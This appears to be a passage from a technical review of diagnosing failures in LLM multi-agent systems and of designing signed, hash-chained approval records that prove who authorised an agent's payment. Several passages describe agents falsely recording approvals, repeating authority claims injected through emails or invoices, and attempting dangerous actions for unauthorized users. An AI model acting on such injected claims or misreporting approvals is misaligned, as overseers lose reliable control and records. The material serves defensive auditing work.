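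SWE-Agent is not a multi-agent system, so in its runs the "agent" blamed for a failure is a component. To record the runs, the researchers used a program that sat between each system and its model provider and copied every request and answer. Each step therefore includes the full text the agent received, its output and any tool calls. The trace's metadata contains the task, the agents' instructions and tools, and the system's design and code.

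Three people with at least a year's experience of building such systems labelled the failures. They first worked alone, then discussed every case that anyone had marked as uncertain, and then checked samples of one another's labels. Agreement was measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In the first round it was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Even with full traces, the labellers often disagreed at first about the exact step.

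In the main test, GPT-4o worked as an agent that could look through all the outputs, open the inputs of any step and submit an answer. Except in the last row below, it also received the correct answer to the task, or the test results for programming tasks.

| What the model could use | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Trace without metadata | 57% | 23% |
| Trace without inputs | 56% | 19% |
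| Trace without either | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace and re-runs | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Full trace, but no correct answer | 59.1% | 26.1% |

The paper's abstract reports that full traces improve accuracy "by up to 76%". This is a relative gain. Accuracy rose by 13 percentage points, from 17% to 30%, so even with full traces the model chose the wrong step in about seven out of ten failures.

Inputs mattered more than metadata for finding the faulty step. OpenTelemetry's default traces omit messages and tool arguments, so they give engineers less information than the model had in even the most limited version of this test, which still included the outputs. A company that keeps those defaults has a strong reason to store the messages and arguments separately.

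Before the re-runs, the model proposed up to three suspect steps and described what the agent should have produced at each. The software then replayed the run to each suspect step, changed the request so that the agent would avoid the supposed mistake, and observed the next three steps. If the agents' behaviour improved, that was further evidence that the step had caused the failure.

Step accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, or about six of the 220 runs. The software stopped the re-runs early because many tasks would have failed anyway for other reasons. The method therefore tests whether a correction helps locally, but can't prove that the original step caused the failure. It also requires a system that is safe to run again. A company could use it on the invoice pipeline only if it replaced the real bank with a simulated one.

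Early errors were especially hard to find in Magentic-One. Accuracy was 8% for the earliest third of the decisive steps, 19% for the middle third and 52% for the last. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may cause no visible trouble until later work fails, whereas late errors tend to leave clear contradictions near where they occur.

### Which step gets the blame

TraceElephant and Who&When define the decisive step differently. Chen and colleagues define it as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent has the job of catching a mistake, the run can still recover until that agent misses it. In their example, one agent invents a fact, and they blame the verifier that should have caught it two steps later but let it through.

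Suppose the Intake agent misreads a digit of the account number, the Checker doesn't notice that the number differs from the one on the purchase order, and the Payer sends the money to the wrong account. The Intake agent is responsible under the Who&When definition, because its misreading is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Under the TraceElephant definition, the Checker is responsible, but the Intake agent would be if nobody had told the Checker to compare account numbers.

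The TraceElephant label therefore depends on each agent's assigned duties, which are part of the metadata. This may be one reason accuracy fell when the researchers removed the metadata. It also means that a method's answer can differ from a benchmark's label and still identify a real fault. Both findings are useful to the company, since one suggests improving how the Intake agent reads invoices and the other suggests improving the check. An incident report should list the first error and every check that missed it.

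Formally, failure is "inevitable" when every possible continuation of the run would fail, but nobody can try them all. Agents also vary between attempts, and Huang and colleagues found that some failed runs succeed when restarted unchanged. The labels are therefore expert judgments about what would probably have happened. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites two other studies for the view that a single labelled step is often ill-defined.

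### Results from the second half of 2026

Several newer methods find the labelled step in Who&When much more often than the 2025 methods did, and they work in quite different ways.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to build a graph of which steps used information from which earlier steps. The method traces the graph back from the wrong answer and looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This identifies up to four possible sources of the failure, and the model judges which one, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. The method does not use the correct answer or re-run anything.

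*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) passes the log through Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, and records the model's internal activations at each step instead of asking it for a verdict. A small second model then ranks the steps by how closely their activations resemble those of known errors. This second model was trained on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs, all from Captain-Agent and Magentic-One, the same two systems that produced the test logs. The training labels came from a majority vote of three language models, and people decided the 384 cases without a majority.

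In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on data other than Who&When and gave its predictions of likely errors to a large model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as hints. On Who&When, the hints raised the large model's step accuracy from 22.3% to 43.5%.

| Method | Test data | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, 184 logs | 69.0% | 44.6% |
| Jiang and colleagues, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Who&When, 184 logs | 67.4% | 43.5% |
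| Jin and colleagues | Who&When, 182 logs | | 41.6% |
| Jin and colleagues | TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | | 35.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, with the correct answer | TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 67.1% | 30.6% |
| Jin and colleagues | TraceElephant, Magentic-One | | 27.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, with the correct answer | TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 67.0% | 30.8% |

The first row combines results that Liao and colleagues report separately for the two kinds of system. The three Who&When results come from almost the same logs, but from different models and training data. All three are about three times the best average from 2025, and the differences between them are too small to matter. Liao and colleagues' method, for example, beat the previous best on the Magentic-One logs by 3.45 percentage points, or two logs out of 58.

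Newer models did not necessarily do better. When Liao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5 or GLM-4.7, step accuracy on the Magentic-One logs fell from 32.8% to between 24.6% and 29.3%, perhaps because their instructions suit GPT-4o particularly well. The newest model Jin and colleagues tested, GPT-5.6 Luna from July, found the labelled step in 29.4% of the Captain-Agent runs and 15.9% of the Magentic-One runs in TraceElephant when it simply read the logs step by step. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

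There is less sign of progress on TraceElephant, where the newer method did better on one system and worse on the other. The comparison is also rough, because Jin and colleagues considered only steps in which a model acted and left out SWE-Agent. "TraceElephant" scores in different papers can come from quite different tests. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) uses 219 of the 220 runs, while *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) removes the recorded inputs so that the traces resemble those in Who&When.

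The highest scores come from failures that researchers created themselves. To build Who&When Pro, a successor with 12,326 runs, researchers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that failed because of it. They therefore know where each error is without relying on expert judgment. Jin and colleagues found the right step in 91.4% of the text-only test runs.

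This does not mean that attribution is almost solved, because the text-only runs are short. They average 5.9 steps, compared with 25.1 in the two TraceElephant systems, and a random guess is right about a quarter of the time. Jin and colleagues had also trained on 5,006 other runs from the same collection. An inserted error may be easier to recognise than a natural one because the text before it came from a run that was going well. Metadata in the files can also reveal where the errors are, and *BLADE* (2026) describes removing it. CoEvo-RSI leaves out the single-agent runs because models already find nearly all the errors in them.

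Performance on one dataset is also a poor guide to performance on another. Jiang and colleagues' small model, working alone, found the right step in 63.3% of runs similar to its training data but only 20.1% of the Who&When logs. Part of a score can also come from guessing by a step's position. In the half of Who&When with automatically assembled teams, always choosing the first step is right 16.1% of the time. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* therefore reports scores as gains over a position-based guess.

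A short list of likely steps may be more useful to an engineer than a single answer. Jin and colleagues' method included the labelled step in its top five suggestions for 78% of the Captain-Agent runs in TraceElephant. Narrowing the search before a model reads the log also seems to help. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested a filter that removes irrelevant details but keeps the context of each call, and the filter improved all six attribution methods it was combined with.

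### Causing faults on purpose

Developers can avoid arguments about the cause by creating the fault themselves. In August 2026, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, presented llmmas-otel, a tool that adds both tracing and deliberate faults to an existing multi-agent system. It uses OpenTelemetry but has its own span names. For a demo in which a Planner writes a plan and a Coder carries it out, the trace looks roughly like this:

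```
session
├── segment: planning
│   └── agent_step: Planner
│       ├── llm_call
│       └── a2a_send (to Coder)
└── segment: coding
    └── agent_step: Coder
        ├── a2a_receive (from Planner)
        └── llm_call
```

A segment is a phase of the work, and "a2a" means agent to agent. The two message spans record the sender, the receiver, a message ID and a digest of the content, so a developer can check that the message arrived unchanged without storing its text.

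The tool can delay or drop a message at either end, or shorten it before sending. It can make an agent's tool time out, return malformed output or appear not to be installed. It can also delay a model call or make it fail, for example with a network error. The affected span stays in its usual place in the tree and gets extra attributes that identify the fault, so a developer can compare a faulty run with a normal one span by span. In the invoice pipeline, a developer could drop the Payer's approval request and check whether an operator can tell it apart from a request the officer has not answered yet.

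The researchers tested the tool on the demo and on ChatDev, a system in which agents with different roles design, write and test software together. They gave each system 30 programming tasks and ran every task five times under each of three conditions: no fault, a one-second delay at the first model call of the planning phase, and a one-second delay to the Planner's message to the Coder. They then calculated

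amplification = (running time with the fault − running time without it) / injected delay

so a value of 1 means that a one-second delay made the run one second longer.

| System | Delayed operation | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | model call | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Demo | message | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| ChatDev | model call | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| ChatDev | message | 59.2 | 6.6 |

On average, ChatDev took 48 or 59 seconds longer after a one-second delay. Seyedghorban and colleagues conclude that a small local fault can cascade through many later interactions. This is possible, since a delay could push a step past its time limit and cause a retry, and nested retries can multiply quickly.

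The medians, however, suggest that chance may explain much of the result. They are far below the means, so some very long runs probably raised the averages. The message delay looks worse by the mean, but the model-call delay looks about twice as bad by the median. The paper doesn't report how much the running times varied, although it acknowledges that the same task can unfold differently from run to run.

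To see how large the effect of chance could be, suppose the running time of a ChatDev task has a standard deviation of one minute. Even if the delay added only its own one second, the difference between the average of five normal runs and the average of five delayed ones would have a standard deviation of about 38 seconds. An amplification of 40 on a single task would therefore be unremarkable. Over 30 tasks, the standard deviation of the mean difference would fall to about 7 seconds. Random variation of this size could explain the medians but not the means, which would require much larger variation, a few extreme runs or a real cascade.

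The researchers could test this by repeating the 150 normal runs and calculating the "amplification" between the two fault-free sets. If it often reached 40 or 50, the delays would not explain the slowdown. They could also use the traces to check whether the delayed runs contained more retries or model calls. The tool does not yet compare runs automatically, so somebody would have to write that analysis.

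The demo results are easier to accept because they are close to 1. Even so, the extra 0.3 seconds after the message delay could be normal variation in the second model call's speed.

### Loops and stalled progress

An operator would prefer to notice trouble while a run is still going. In their June 2026 study of wasted computation, Li and colleagues tested warning signals that a program can calculate cheaply from the events as they arrive:

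- For loops, the program reduces each action to a standard form and looks for repeats, including two actions that alternate.
- For stalled progress, it counts the steps that produce no new sources or facts.
- For unreliable tools, it looks for several failed calls in a row.
- For wasted budget, it compares the tokens already spent with the limit and with recent progress.

In one run, the agents searched twice for the indentation of an Audre Lorde poem and then kept reopening the same web pages. Every tool call succeeded, so an error dashboard would have shown nothing wrong, but the loop signal detected the repetition.

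Of the 165 runs, 67 ended without a usable answer, and 56 of these had produced at least one warning. Stopping those 56 runs at the first warning would have saved an average of 58.1% of their tokens.

But the study's counts imply that 27 of the 98 runs with a usable answer also had a warning, so stopping every run at its first warning would also have ended these runs before they recovered. In one, three attempts to run code failed, but the agents had found good evidence elsewhere and produced a well-supported answer. Li and colleagues recommend responding to a warning by changing the search strategy or requesting better evidence rather than stopping the run.

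In a test of this approach, eight of ten tasks ended with a usable answer. The share of tokens used after the first warning in failed runs was 30.4%, compared with 63.8% for tasks of the same difficulty in the main experiment. The lower figure comes from a single failed run, so it is not evidence that the approach works.

Loop detection also helps diagnose a failure after it happens. When Liao and colleagues removed loop detection from their method, step accuracy on the logs from automatically assembled teams fell from 50.0% to 33.3%.

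The signals would need adjusting for a pipeline that waits for people. If the Payer checked the approval system every minute for the officer's decision, it would repeat the same action and get no new information while the officer was away. The signals would then classify it as stuck in a loop, even though it was working correctly.

### Deadlock between agents

Attribution benchmarks contain little evidence about deadlock between agents that work at the same time. Both Who&When and TraceElephant assume that exactly one agent acts at each step. Two agents can still get stuck in a loop with each other, but they cannot request the same resource at the same moment.

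*DPBench* was built to study that situation and is based on the dining philosophers, a classic computer science puzzle. The philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left at once, nobody can pick up a second one.

Simultaneous play often ended in deadlock, but when the agents took turns, four of the six models had no deadlocks. The 95% confidence interval extended to 16.1%, which corresponds to about 20 runs without a deadlock, so the true rate for these models could still be above 10%. Still, the contrast suggests that simultaneous play caused much of the problem. In the study, group size, the coordination strategy in the prompt and the opportunity to communicate before acting also affected the outcome.

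A developer can apply this without waiting for better models. If several agents need the same database record or bank connection, ordinary software can give them access one at a time. This does not remove every cause of deadlock, but the agents don't have to negotiate over who goes first.

### From failed tasks to live systems

Answer keys or tests had already shown that every run in Who&When and TraceElephant failed. An accounts department has no answer key for its invoices, so it first has to discover that a payment was wrong, and the attribution scores do not measure that. A method that always identifies a source of failure will also identify one in a successful run, where it may well find a real but harmless error, like those Huang and colleagues found in many successful runs.

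When failures are rare, most warnings can be false alarms. In the study by Li and colleagues, warnings appeared in 84% of failed runs and 28% of the others. At those rates, a department that processed 200 invoices a day, two of which went wrong, would get about 57 warnings a day, and on average fewer than two would concern a real failure. The rates for invoices would be different, because the study used GAIA questions, which are much harder than routine payments, but a collection of failed runs isn't enough to work them out.

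The Who&When tasks also lack much of what makes a live pipeline hard to diagnose. They are questions and programming problems with no suppliers, payments or finance officers, so none of the labelled failures involves an approval that arrived late or covered a different action. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) describes a closer match called AgentRx, a collection of 115 labelled failures, including some from incident management. The systems in Who&When ran on GPT-4o, and newer models may fail in other ways. A live system also changes when developers update a model or a prompt, so last month's most frequent source of failures may no longer be the right one to fix.

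The records may not show where a failure began. TelemetrySuffBench tests whether a trace lets an investigator distinguish the origin of a fault from its first visible effect and from later symptoms. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and warn that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. The TraceElephant labels have the same limit, because the experts worked from the recorded traces and could not attribute a failure to an unrecorded event.

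A company can get more relevant evidence from its own pipeline. It could run 50 test invoices through a copy connected to a simulated bank and introduce a known fault into ten of the runs, such as a changed digit, a lost approval request or a tool that returns old data. Engineers who did not know which runs were faulty would try to identify them and the steps responsible using only the records. The company would learn how many faults the engineers missed, how many sound runs they wrongly suspected, and which missing records would have helped.

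## Record designs that prove who approved what

Engineers mostly use traces and event histories to find faults. An auditor or a court may instead want proof that an authorised person approved a particular action before it happened. They may also have no reason to trust the company that supplies the proof.

### Laws that require records and approvals

In the invoice example, the company's own policy requires a finance officer to approve payments above €10,000. European law adds requirements for some AI systems and some payments.

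Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Article 19 requires the logs to be kept for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (Future of Life Institute). Financial institutions keep them with the documents that financial services law already requires.

As adopted in 2024, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, for example by overriding an output or stopping the system. It does not prescribe a form for approval records. Article 12(3)(d), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, comes closest by requiring logs to identify the people who verified a result, but it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database.

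None of these articles applies yet. The law firm Cooley reports that the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in an amending regulation published on 24 July 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Annex III uses include education and employment, according to the law firm Garrigues. Annex III doesn't list paying suppliers, so the rules probably don't cover the invoice pipeline, though they would cover a pipeline that screened job applicants. The official technical standards are also late. By October only one had appeared, on quality management, so companies don't yet have a standard for logs.

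The European rules on payments are more specific about what an approval must cover. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) explains that the code a payer uses to authorise a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and a change to either makes the code invalid. The rules exempt some dedicated corporate payment systems, so the company in the example would have to ask its bank whether its payments are exempt. The rules also concern only what the payer tells the bank, so a valid code does not show that the person who entered it had authority within the company, or that the invoice was genuine. Even so, linking an approval to what the approver saw is a good model for approvals inside a pipeline.

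### Why "approved: true" is weak evidence

Many systems record an approval as a single value, such as `approved: true`, which doesn't identify a person, an action or a rule. If the Payer wrote that value, the only evidence that anyone authorised the Payer is its own record. The value can also be wrong. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the public workflows tested wrote `Status=Approved` in its branch for rejected requests.

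An agent's statement that somebody told it to go ahead is even weaker evidence. Agents read emails, documents and tool results, and a language model cannot verify who wrote them. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) points out that anyone who controls part of that text can create the appearance of authority. If the invoice said that the finance officer had agreed, the Payer might repeat the claim.

Even a genuine click by the officer may not be enough. If the officer clicked "approve" for the whole run, the record does not show which account number the officer agreed to. Kodathala and colleagues therefore set two conditions for an approval that protects an action. Someone who has taken control of the agent must be unable to produce the approval, and the approval must cover exactly the action that the system carries out.

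Keeping different kinds of evidence separate also helps. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) distinguishes evidence of identity, authorisation and execution. In the invoice run, a login credential can show that the Payer made a call, the approval record can show that the officer permitted the payment, and the bank's log can show that the money moved. A company that has only the credential and the bank's log cannot infer that the officer permitted the payment.

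### What a strong record contains

For the invoice, a strong approval record would have these fields:

| Field | Content for the invoice | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Action | €12,400 to the account ending 4471 for invoice 2026-0417, digest 7c1e | whether the company paid what the officer approved |
| Approver | the finance officer's staff number and registered key | who decided |
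| Role | authority to approve payments above €10,000 on that day | whether this person could decide |
| Requester | the site manager | whether somebody approved their own order |
| Display | a copy of the text that the officer saw | what the officer could have known |
| Rule | payments policy, version 6 | why the payment needed approval |
| Time | requested 13:41:25, signed 13:58:09 | whether the approval came first |
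| Expiry | 17:00, one payment only | whether the approval was still valid |
| Outcome | bank debit at 13:58:16, key K-88 | what happened afterwards |

The system should write the same record when the officer refuses. Otherwise, as with traces, nobody can distinguish a refusal from a request that never arrived.

An approver's role has to be checked against a source outside the approval record. A signature can show that an officer's key was used to approve a payment, but only the company's list of authorised people, as it stood that day, can show that the officer was allowed to approve it. If the company overwrites this list whenever somebody changes jobs, an auditor can't check whether last year's approvers were authorised.

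### Building the record for €12,400

The approval system first writes the action in a standard form. The same payment can appear as "12,400.00", "12400" or "€12.400", and each version would produce a different digest. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández explain that, without a standard form, two identical requests may not match, and people may disagree about what somebody authorised. Kodathala and colleagues use a published standard, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which fixes details such as the order of the fields and the spaces between them. The company still has to set its own rules for values, such as two decimal places and no thousands separator. The result could look like this, with the account number shortened:

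```
{"account":"DE…4471","amount":"EUR 12400.00","invoice":"2026-0417"}
```

Any detail missing from the standard form can change later without changing the digest. The form should therefore include everything that could affect the officer's decision.

Next, the approval system computes the digest. SHA-256, a common method, turns text of any length into 64 characters. The printed code 7c1e is only the first four. Four such characters have just 65,536 possible combinations, so some of a large company's payments would share the same short code, and programs must always compare the full value.

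The officer then needs to see the action. The approval system should generate the text shown on the officer's phone from the standard form, and take the supplier's name from the supplier register, because an account number alone means little to most people. The text might be "Pay €12,400.00 to Example Drainage, account ending 4471, for invoice 2026-0417, ordered by the site manager". Any explanation the Payer adds should appear in a separate box labelled as the agent's own words. In ASU (Agent Step-Up), a design by Kodathala and colleagues, this explanation is never part of what the officer signs.

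To approve, the officer signs with a *passkey*, which is a pair of keys. The officer's phone controls the private key, and the company stores the public key. The private key produces signatures. Anyone with the public key can check a signature but cannot make one. The approval system sends the phone a *challenge*, a value to sign, which in ASU contains a commitment to the action's digest. For the invoice, the challenge should also cover the approval number A-31, the rule, the expiry time, a random number that prevents reuse, and a digest of the text on the screen. Extending the deadline or replacing the displayed text after signing would then invalidate the signature.

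Before paying, the *executor* (the program that sends the instruction to the bank) should compute the digest itself from the instruction it is about to send, rather than accept a digest from the Payer. If the result differs from 7c1e, the executor stops. It also checks the signature, the expiry time and the officer's authority.

The authorised action could still change between the check and the payment, and Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández call it an open problem to prove that it hasn't. ASU reduces this risk by storing the action when it asks for approval and later executing the stored copy, so the agent cannot supply a different one.

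The executor also has to mark the approval as used. It should check that A-31 is unused and reserve it for key K-88 in one indivisible operation, so that two copies of the Payer cannot both find it available. The retry at 14:02 can go ahead because it has the same key. If the executor crashes after reserving A-31 but before paying, it can safely try again with K-88. This matters because an approval system can fail in two ways. Deng and colleagues define separate tests for them: a refused action must never happen, and an approved action that is still valid must be completed within a set time.

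The bank answers after the officer has signed, so the signed text cannot include the outcome. A second entry records the outcome, with a reference to A-31 and the bank's reference for the debit.

Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols, to show that an ASU approval is valid for only one action and can be used only once. The proofs depend on three stated assumptions, including that the software displaying the action shows it accurately. In 27,108 scripted trials, ASU also stopped every attempt to reuse an approval, widen its scope or apply it to a different action.

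### Who produces the evidence

An approval record is only as reliable as the program that writes it. Three designs from 2026 place that program in different parts of the system. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies a layer that checks agents' actions before tools carry them out. Kodathala's aiAuthZ moves the decision to a separate machine. In *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt for it.

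| Design | Who produces the evidence | Record for the invoice | What an auditor must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errico's AARM | a layer between the agents and their tools | the payment call, the rule, the officer's decision and the result | the layer, its policies, its signing keys and the machines it runs on |
| Kodathala's aiAuthZ | an authorisation program on a separate host | the identity under which the Payer acted and whether policy allowed the call | that host, the secrecy of users' keys, and the absence of any other route to the bank |
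| Figuera's receipts | the bank | digests of the instruction and the reply, the result and the time | the bank, the register of service keys and the log that stores the receipts |

AARM is a specification published in February. A conforming system can allow an action, refuse it, change it, pause it for a person's approval, or defer it until more information arrives. The system must sign a receipt for every action, and outsiders must be able to check the receipt offline. Each receipt must record the tool and its parameters, the people and programs involved, the rule applied, and the approver's identity, what they decided and when.

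For an approval, that list has no field for what the approver saw or when the approval expires, and it does not require the approver's own signature. The receipt therefore shows only that the layer recorded an approval by the officer. AARM also lets the layer change an action. If the layer changes a payment after the officer has approved it, the digest no longer matches, so any changes should come before the request for approval.

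In AARM, Errico forbids a mode in which actions bypass policy checks, yet lists "fail open" as a possible setting for the version that runs inside the agent's own software. That setting lets actions go ahead when the checking system is unavailable. A buyer should test what happens to a payment when the checking system is down.

aiAuthZ, from July, keeps the rules and keys on a host to which the agent has no credentials. Each user's message carries a tag computed with that user's secret key, and every tool call must refer to the most recent verified message. The host then checks the user's role and the call's arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, and logs its decision. This works well for an assistant that answers to one person at a time. The invoice pipeline starts when an invoice arrives, without a message from anyone, so the company would have to run it under a system identity.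 The log would then contain that identity instead of the finance officer's.

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight scenarios in which an unauthorized user asked for a dangerous action. Most models attempted at least some of these actions, and aiAuthZ blocked every attempt, as expected, because the policy denied those tools to that user. In a test with a simulated bank, a list of known payees blocked all seven calls that an attacker had prompted, but it also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. In the invoice example, somebody would have to add each new supplier to the register before the first payment.

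The main weakness of aiAuthZ as evidence is that the host and the user share a secret key. The host could have produced any tag itself, so a tag can serve as proof for the company that runs the host but not for an outsider who distrusts the company. Kodathala acknowledges this and suggests public-key signatures where outsiders need proof. The original design also had no step for a person to approve a specific action. ASU, from October, adds both public-key signatures and an approval step.

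Figuera objects that in most monitoring products, the party that acts also writes the log. In Figuera's design, the bank signs the receipt instead, so neither the agents nor the company can forge it. The bank encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then adds it to a public log that nobody can change unnoticed. The overhead was small, with each receipt taking about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time to create and occupying 467 bytes.

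Such a receipt would show what the bank received and did, but not whether anyone had approved it. The Payer could include the number A-31 in the instruction, and the bank could copy it into an optional field, but the bank would not know whether A-31 was genuine. The bank's digest would match 7c1e only if both sides used the same standard form. Figuera wrote in May that no services had adopted the protocol, so these points are theoretical for now. An ordinary bank statement already gives the company an independent record of its payments, but it has no signature tying each payment to a digest.

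These designs can be combined. For the invoice, the officer's phone should sign the approval, a separate host should enforce it, and the bank's log should supply the outcome. Only that host should store the bank password, so that a payment tool that skips the checks has no password to use. In aiAuthZ, a component called a credential broker does this. With this arrangement, a false record of an approved payment would require a fault or dishonesty in more than one place.

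### Hash-chained logs

The company could still edit its approval records before an audit. A *hash-chained log* makes such edits visible by including in each entry a digest of the one before. If eₙ is the content of entry n and H is the digest function, the entry's digest is

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, eₙ)

Suppose entry 208 contains approval A-31, and somebody later changes the approval's expiry from 17:00 to 18:00. The digest of entry 208 changes, so it no longer matches the value the company used to compute entry 209. A program that recalculates the chain from the start will report a break there. In aiAuthZ, the report also distinguishes a changed entry from a gap in the numbering.

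*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) sets out requirements for a complete record of this kind. For every action that needs a record, the log must tie together the agent's identity, the inputs and outputs, and the action's place in the sequence. If anyone, including the agent or its operator, later changes one of these, a checker must be able to locate and reject the altered entry.

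A hash chain alone does not achieve this, because it can only show that the entries are consistent with each other. Somebody with full control of the database could rewrite an entry and recalculate every later digest, or remove the newest entries, and the chain would still be consistent. To expose such changes, the company can regularly send the latest digest to a place it can't edit, such as an outside auditor's archive. If it does this once an hour, a change to anything older than an hour will show up. With 200 invoices in an eight-hour day, about 25 are unprotected just before each new digest goes out. The company could also send the digest after every approval above €10,000.

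A chain also doesn't make entries true or complete. If the Payer wrote `approved: true` without asking anyone, the chain preserves that false entry, and a payment that nobody logged leaves no gap. Figuera warns that a public log might similarly return only ten receipts when twenty exist, and each of the ten would pass every check. To guard against this, the owner can download the whole log, query several independent logs, or ask for a signed statement that the response is complete.

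Privacy law can require a company to delete personal data, which seems to conflict with a log that nobody may edit. aiAuthZ handles this by encrypting the contents and storing them outside the part that the chain protects. It can then erase the contents and keep the row with its digests, so the chain remains valid. But an auditor can then no longer see which account number the officer approved, so the company needs to keep the payment details for as long as it may have to prove the approval.

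### Checking payments against approvals

An audit should take its list of payments from the bank, because the pipeline's own log may be incomplete. In their experiments, Deng and colleagues likewise check each decision against the actual change in the business system, instead of asking a language model to judge whether the agent behaved well.

For the invoice pipeline, the procedure could have six steps:

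1. The auditor gets a list of debits directly from the bank, for every account that the company holds. The list includes all debits above €10,000 and any smaller ones that together exceed it for the same invoice.
2. A program puts each debit into the standard form and computes its digest.
3. The program checks the approval log's hash chain against the latest digest held outside the company.
4. For each debit, the program looks for an approval with the same digest. If there is none, it searches by invoice number.
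5. It checks the approver's signature, their authority on that day, whether they were also the requester, the times, and whether another payment had already used the approval.
6. It sorts the debits by result, and a person investigates every one that did not match.

The audit of one afternoon might produce this list:

| Bank debit | Amount | Digest | Approval found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
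| 13:58:16 | €12,400 | 7c1e | A-31 for 7c1e, signed 13:58:09 | matched |
| 14:20:40 | €18,000 | 3d90 | none | missing |
| 15:05:12 | €11,250 | b7a2 | A-33 for 52fe, same invoice number | mismatched |
| 16:10:03 | €12,400 | 7c1e | A-31, already used at 13:58:16 | reused |
| 17:30:51 | €15,600 | e41c | A-34 for e41c, valid until 17:00 | late |

The first debit matches even though the Payer made two attempts, because the bank paid only once. A debit is also "late" if the approval came after the payment. When the two are only seconds apart, the auditor should rely on the links between messages, not on the clocks. Some banks book payments in batches, so the time the bank received the instruction is better evidence than the booking time.

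An approval may be missing because the company lost the record, the executor skipped the check, or somebody paid the invoice outside the pipeline. The auditor can look for a copy of the signed approval elsewhere, but should not accept an approval created after the fact. If the digests don't match, the auditor has to compare the two standard forms to find out what differs, which is one reason to store the full text of each action. A wrong account number is usually more serious than a typing error in an invoice number.

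The invoice number is less independent than the other fields because the bank gets it only from the payment reference, which the Payer wrote. The amount and the account come from the bank's own records. If the auditor doubts the invoice number, the supplier can confirm which invoice the payment settled.

The auditor should also trace decisions to payments. An approval without a debit may mean that the pipeline lost approved work, and a refusal followed by a debit is a serious fault. Confirming that the pipeline contains an approval gate is not enough, because the workflow that wrote `Status=Approved` after a rejection had a gate and passed Deng and colleagues' check for one.

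A program can do the matching, so there is little reason to check only a sample. If an auditor checked 100 randomly chosen payments by hand and found no faults, up to about 3% of all payments could still be faulty, at 95% confidence.

The same method works for other actions if an independent list exists. The auditor could start from the mail server's log for emails to customers, and from the database's log for deleted records. If the only list of actions comes from the agent that performed them, the auditor cannot show that the approvals cover every action.

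### What a signature does not prove

The main objection to these designs is that a signature proves only that somebody used a key. The finance officer may have approved the payment without reading it, misunderstood it, or lent the phone to a colleague. An audit could then classify every payment as matched even though nobody had thought about any of them.

Kodathala and colleagues accept much of this objection and separate two claims. Anyone with the public key can verify that the officer's device signed the digest for approval A-31. The stronger claim, that the officer saw the payment details, holds only if the software displayed them accurately. A passkey device signs the challenge without displaying it, so the officer depends on what the page shows. The record should therefore include the displayed text, and a program outside the agent's control should produce it.

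Some evidence suggests that the source of the text an approver reads matters. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 language models act as approvers. In one case, the agent's description of an email left out an additional recipient. All 15 models approved the email when they read that description, and all 15 refused when they read text that the approval system had produced from the actual call. Across all cases, the share of harmful requests the models caught rose from 30% to 98%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. These results support the display rule, but the study involved no human approvers, and a tired officer may not read as carefully as a language model.

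A second reply is that paper signatures have the same weakness. A signature on a payment form doesn't prove that the signer read it, but it establishes who is responsible and prevents anyone from changing the amount afterwards. A signed approval record does both, and it also rules out the agent having invented the approval, which makes it a large improvement on `approved: true`.

Better cryptography won't stop a person from approving a harmful request. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, moving the approval to a second device brought no measurable benefit over a trusted display on the agent's own machine. When there were many requests, a simulated human approver eventually approved a harmful one in 45% to 60% of trials, despite ASU's limits on volume. Errico lists approval fatigue as an unsolved problem and suggests asking for approval according to risk, or grouping similar actions.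 If the officer approves five invoices together, the signature should cover all five digests, and the screen should list all five payments.

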